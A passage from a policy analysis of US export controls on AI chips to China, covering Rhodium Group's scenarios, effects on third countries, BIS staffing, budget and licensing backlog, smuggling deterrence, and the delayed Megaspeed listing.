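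Rhodium's scenarios vary Chinese chip production separately from American policy. If strict enforcement caused that production to grow quickly instead of slowly, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030, the same as under a deal with slow growth. The controls would then have widened the American lead for only a few years. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how soon AI can build better AI without human help. People who expect that soon care most about 2027, when enforcement widens the gap most, while those who expect gradual progress have more reason to worry about the Chinese industry of 2030.

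The effect on third countries is even less certain. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that limiting chip exports to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia could lead to a rival set of AI technologies centred on China. BIS never enforced that earlier rule, so nobody could test the prediction. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, but the government withdrew the statement a day later. Huawei had few chips to spare for export then. If its production grows, operators waiting for an American licence will be obvious customers.

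### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

BIS had fewer than 600 employees in 2025 and a budget of $191 million. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, though the administration had asked for $303 million. That is about 2 percent of the $11 billion in suspicious server trade that SemiAnalysis estimates for 2026, and it also has to pay for controls on other goods, from machine tools to night-vision equipment. In 2024 BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

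There is no official count of the data centres or customers that section 744.24 covers, but estimates of remote access give a rough idea of the number. Chinese companies may be renting 400,000 to 800,000 Blackwell-equivalents outside the United States. Since 300 of them reach the threshold, there could in theory be as many as 2,700 covered deployments. But most rented chips are probably in much larger clusters, and at an average of 5,000 chips per cluster there would be only 80 to 160 deployments.

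BIS could visit 160 sites once a year. It carried out more than 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023, so these visits would take about a tenth of that effort. Inspectors can count chips in a day or two, but finding out who ultimately uses them takes far longer.

Licensing may be the bigger bottleneck. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck at BIS, a backlog one official called the worst in more than 30 years. The bureau now also has to handle applications from operators with Chinese customers, all due by mid-February, and from ordinary buyers in five more countries. If it cannot keep up, the delays will in effect ban even the companies it means to approve.

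Private companies make up for some of the shortage. Dell, Nvidia and the banks stopped deals without a visit from a BIS officer, because they have more to lose from a violation than from a cancelled order. Small traders have less to lose. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* says that past smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to penalties. The maximum civil fine is twice a shipment's value. If a trader's profit is half the shipment's value, even that fine is a deterrent only when the chance of having to pay it is at least one in four.

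Staff and money help only if officials act. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that it delayed listing the company for months while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed for the listing. The department listed Megaspeed on November 23, after the press had exposed the case.
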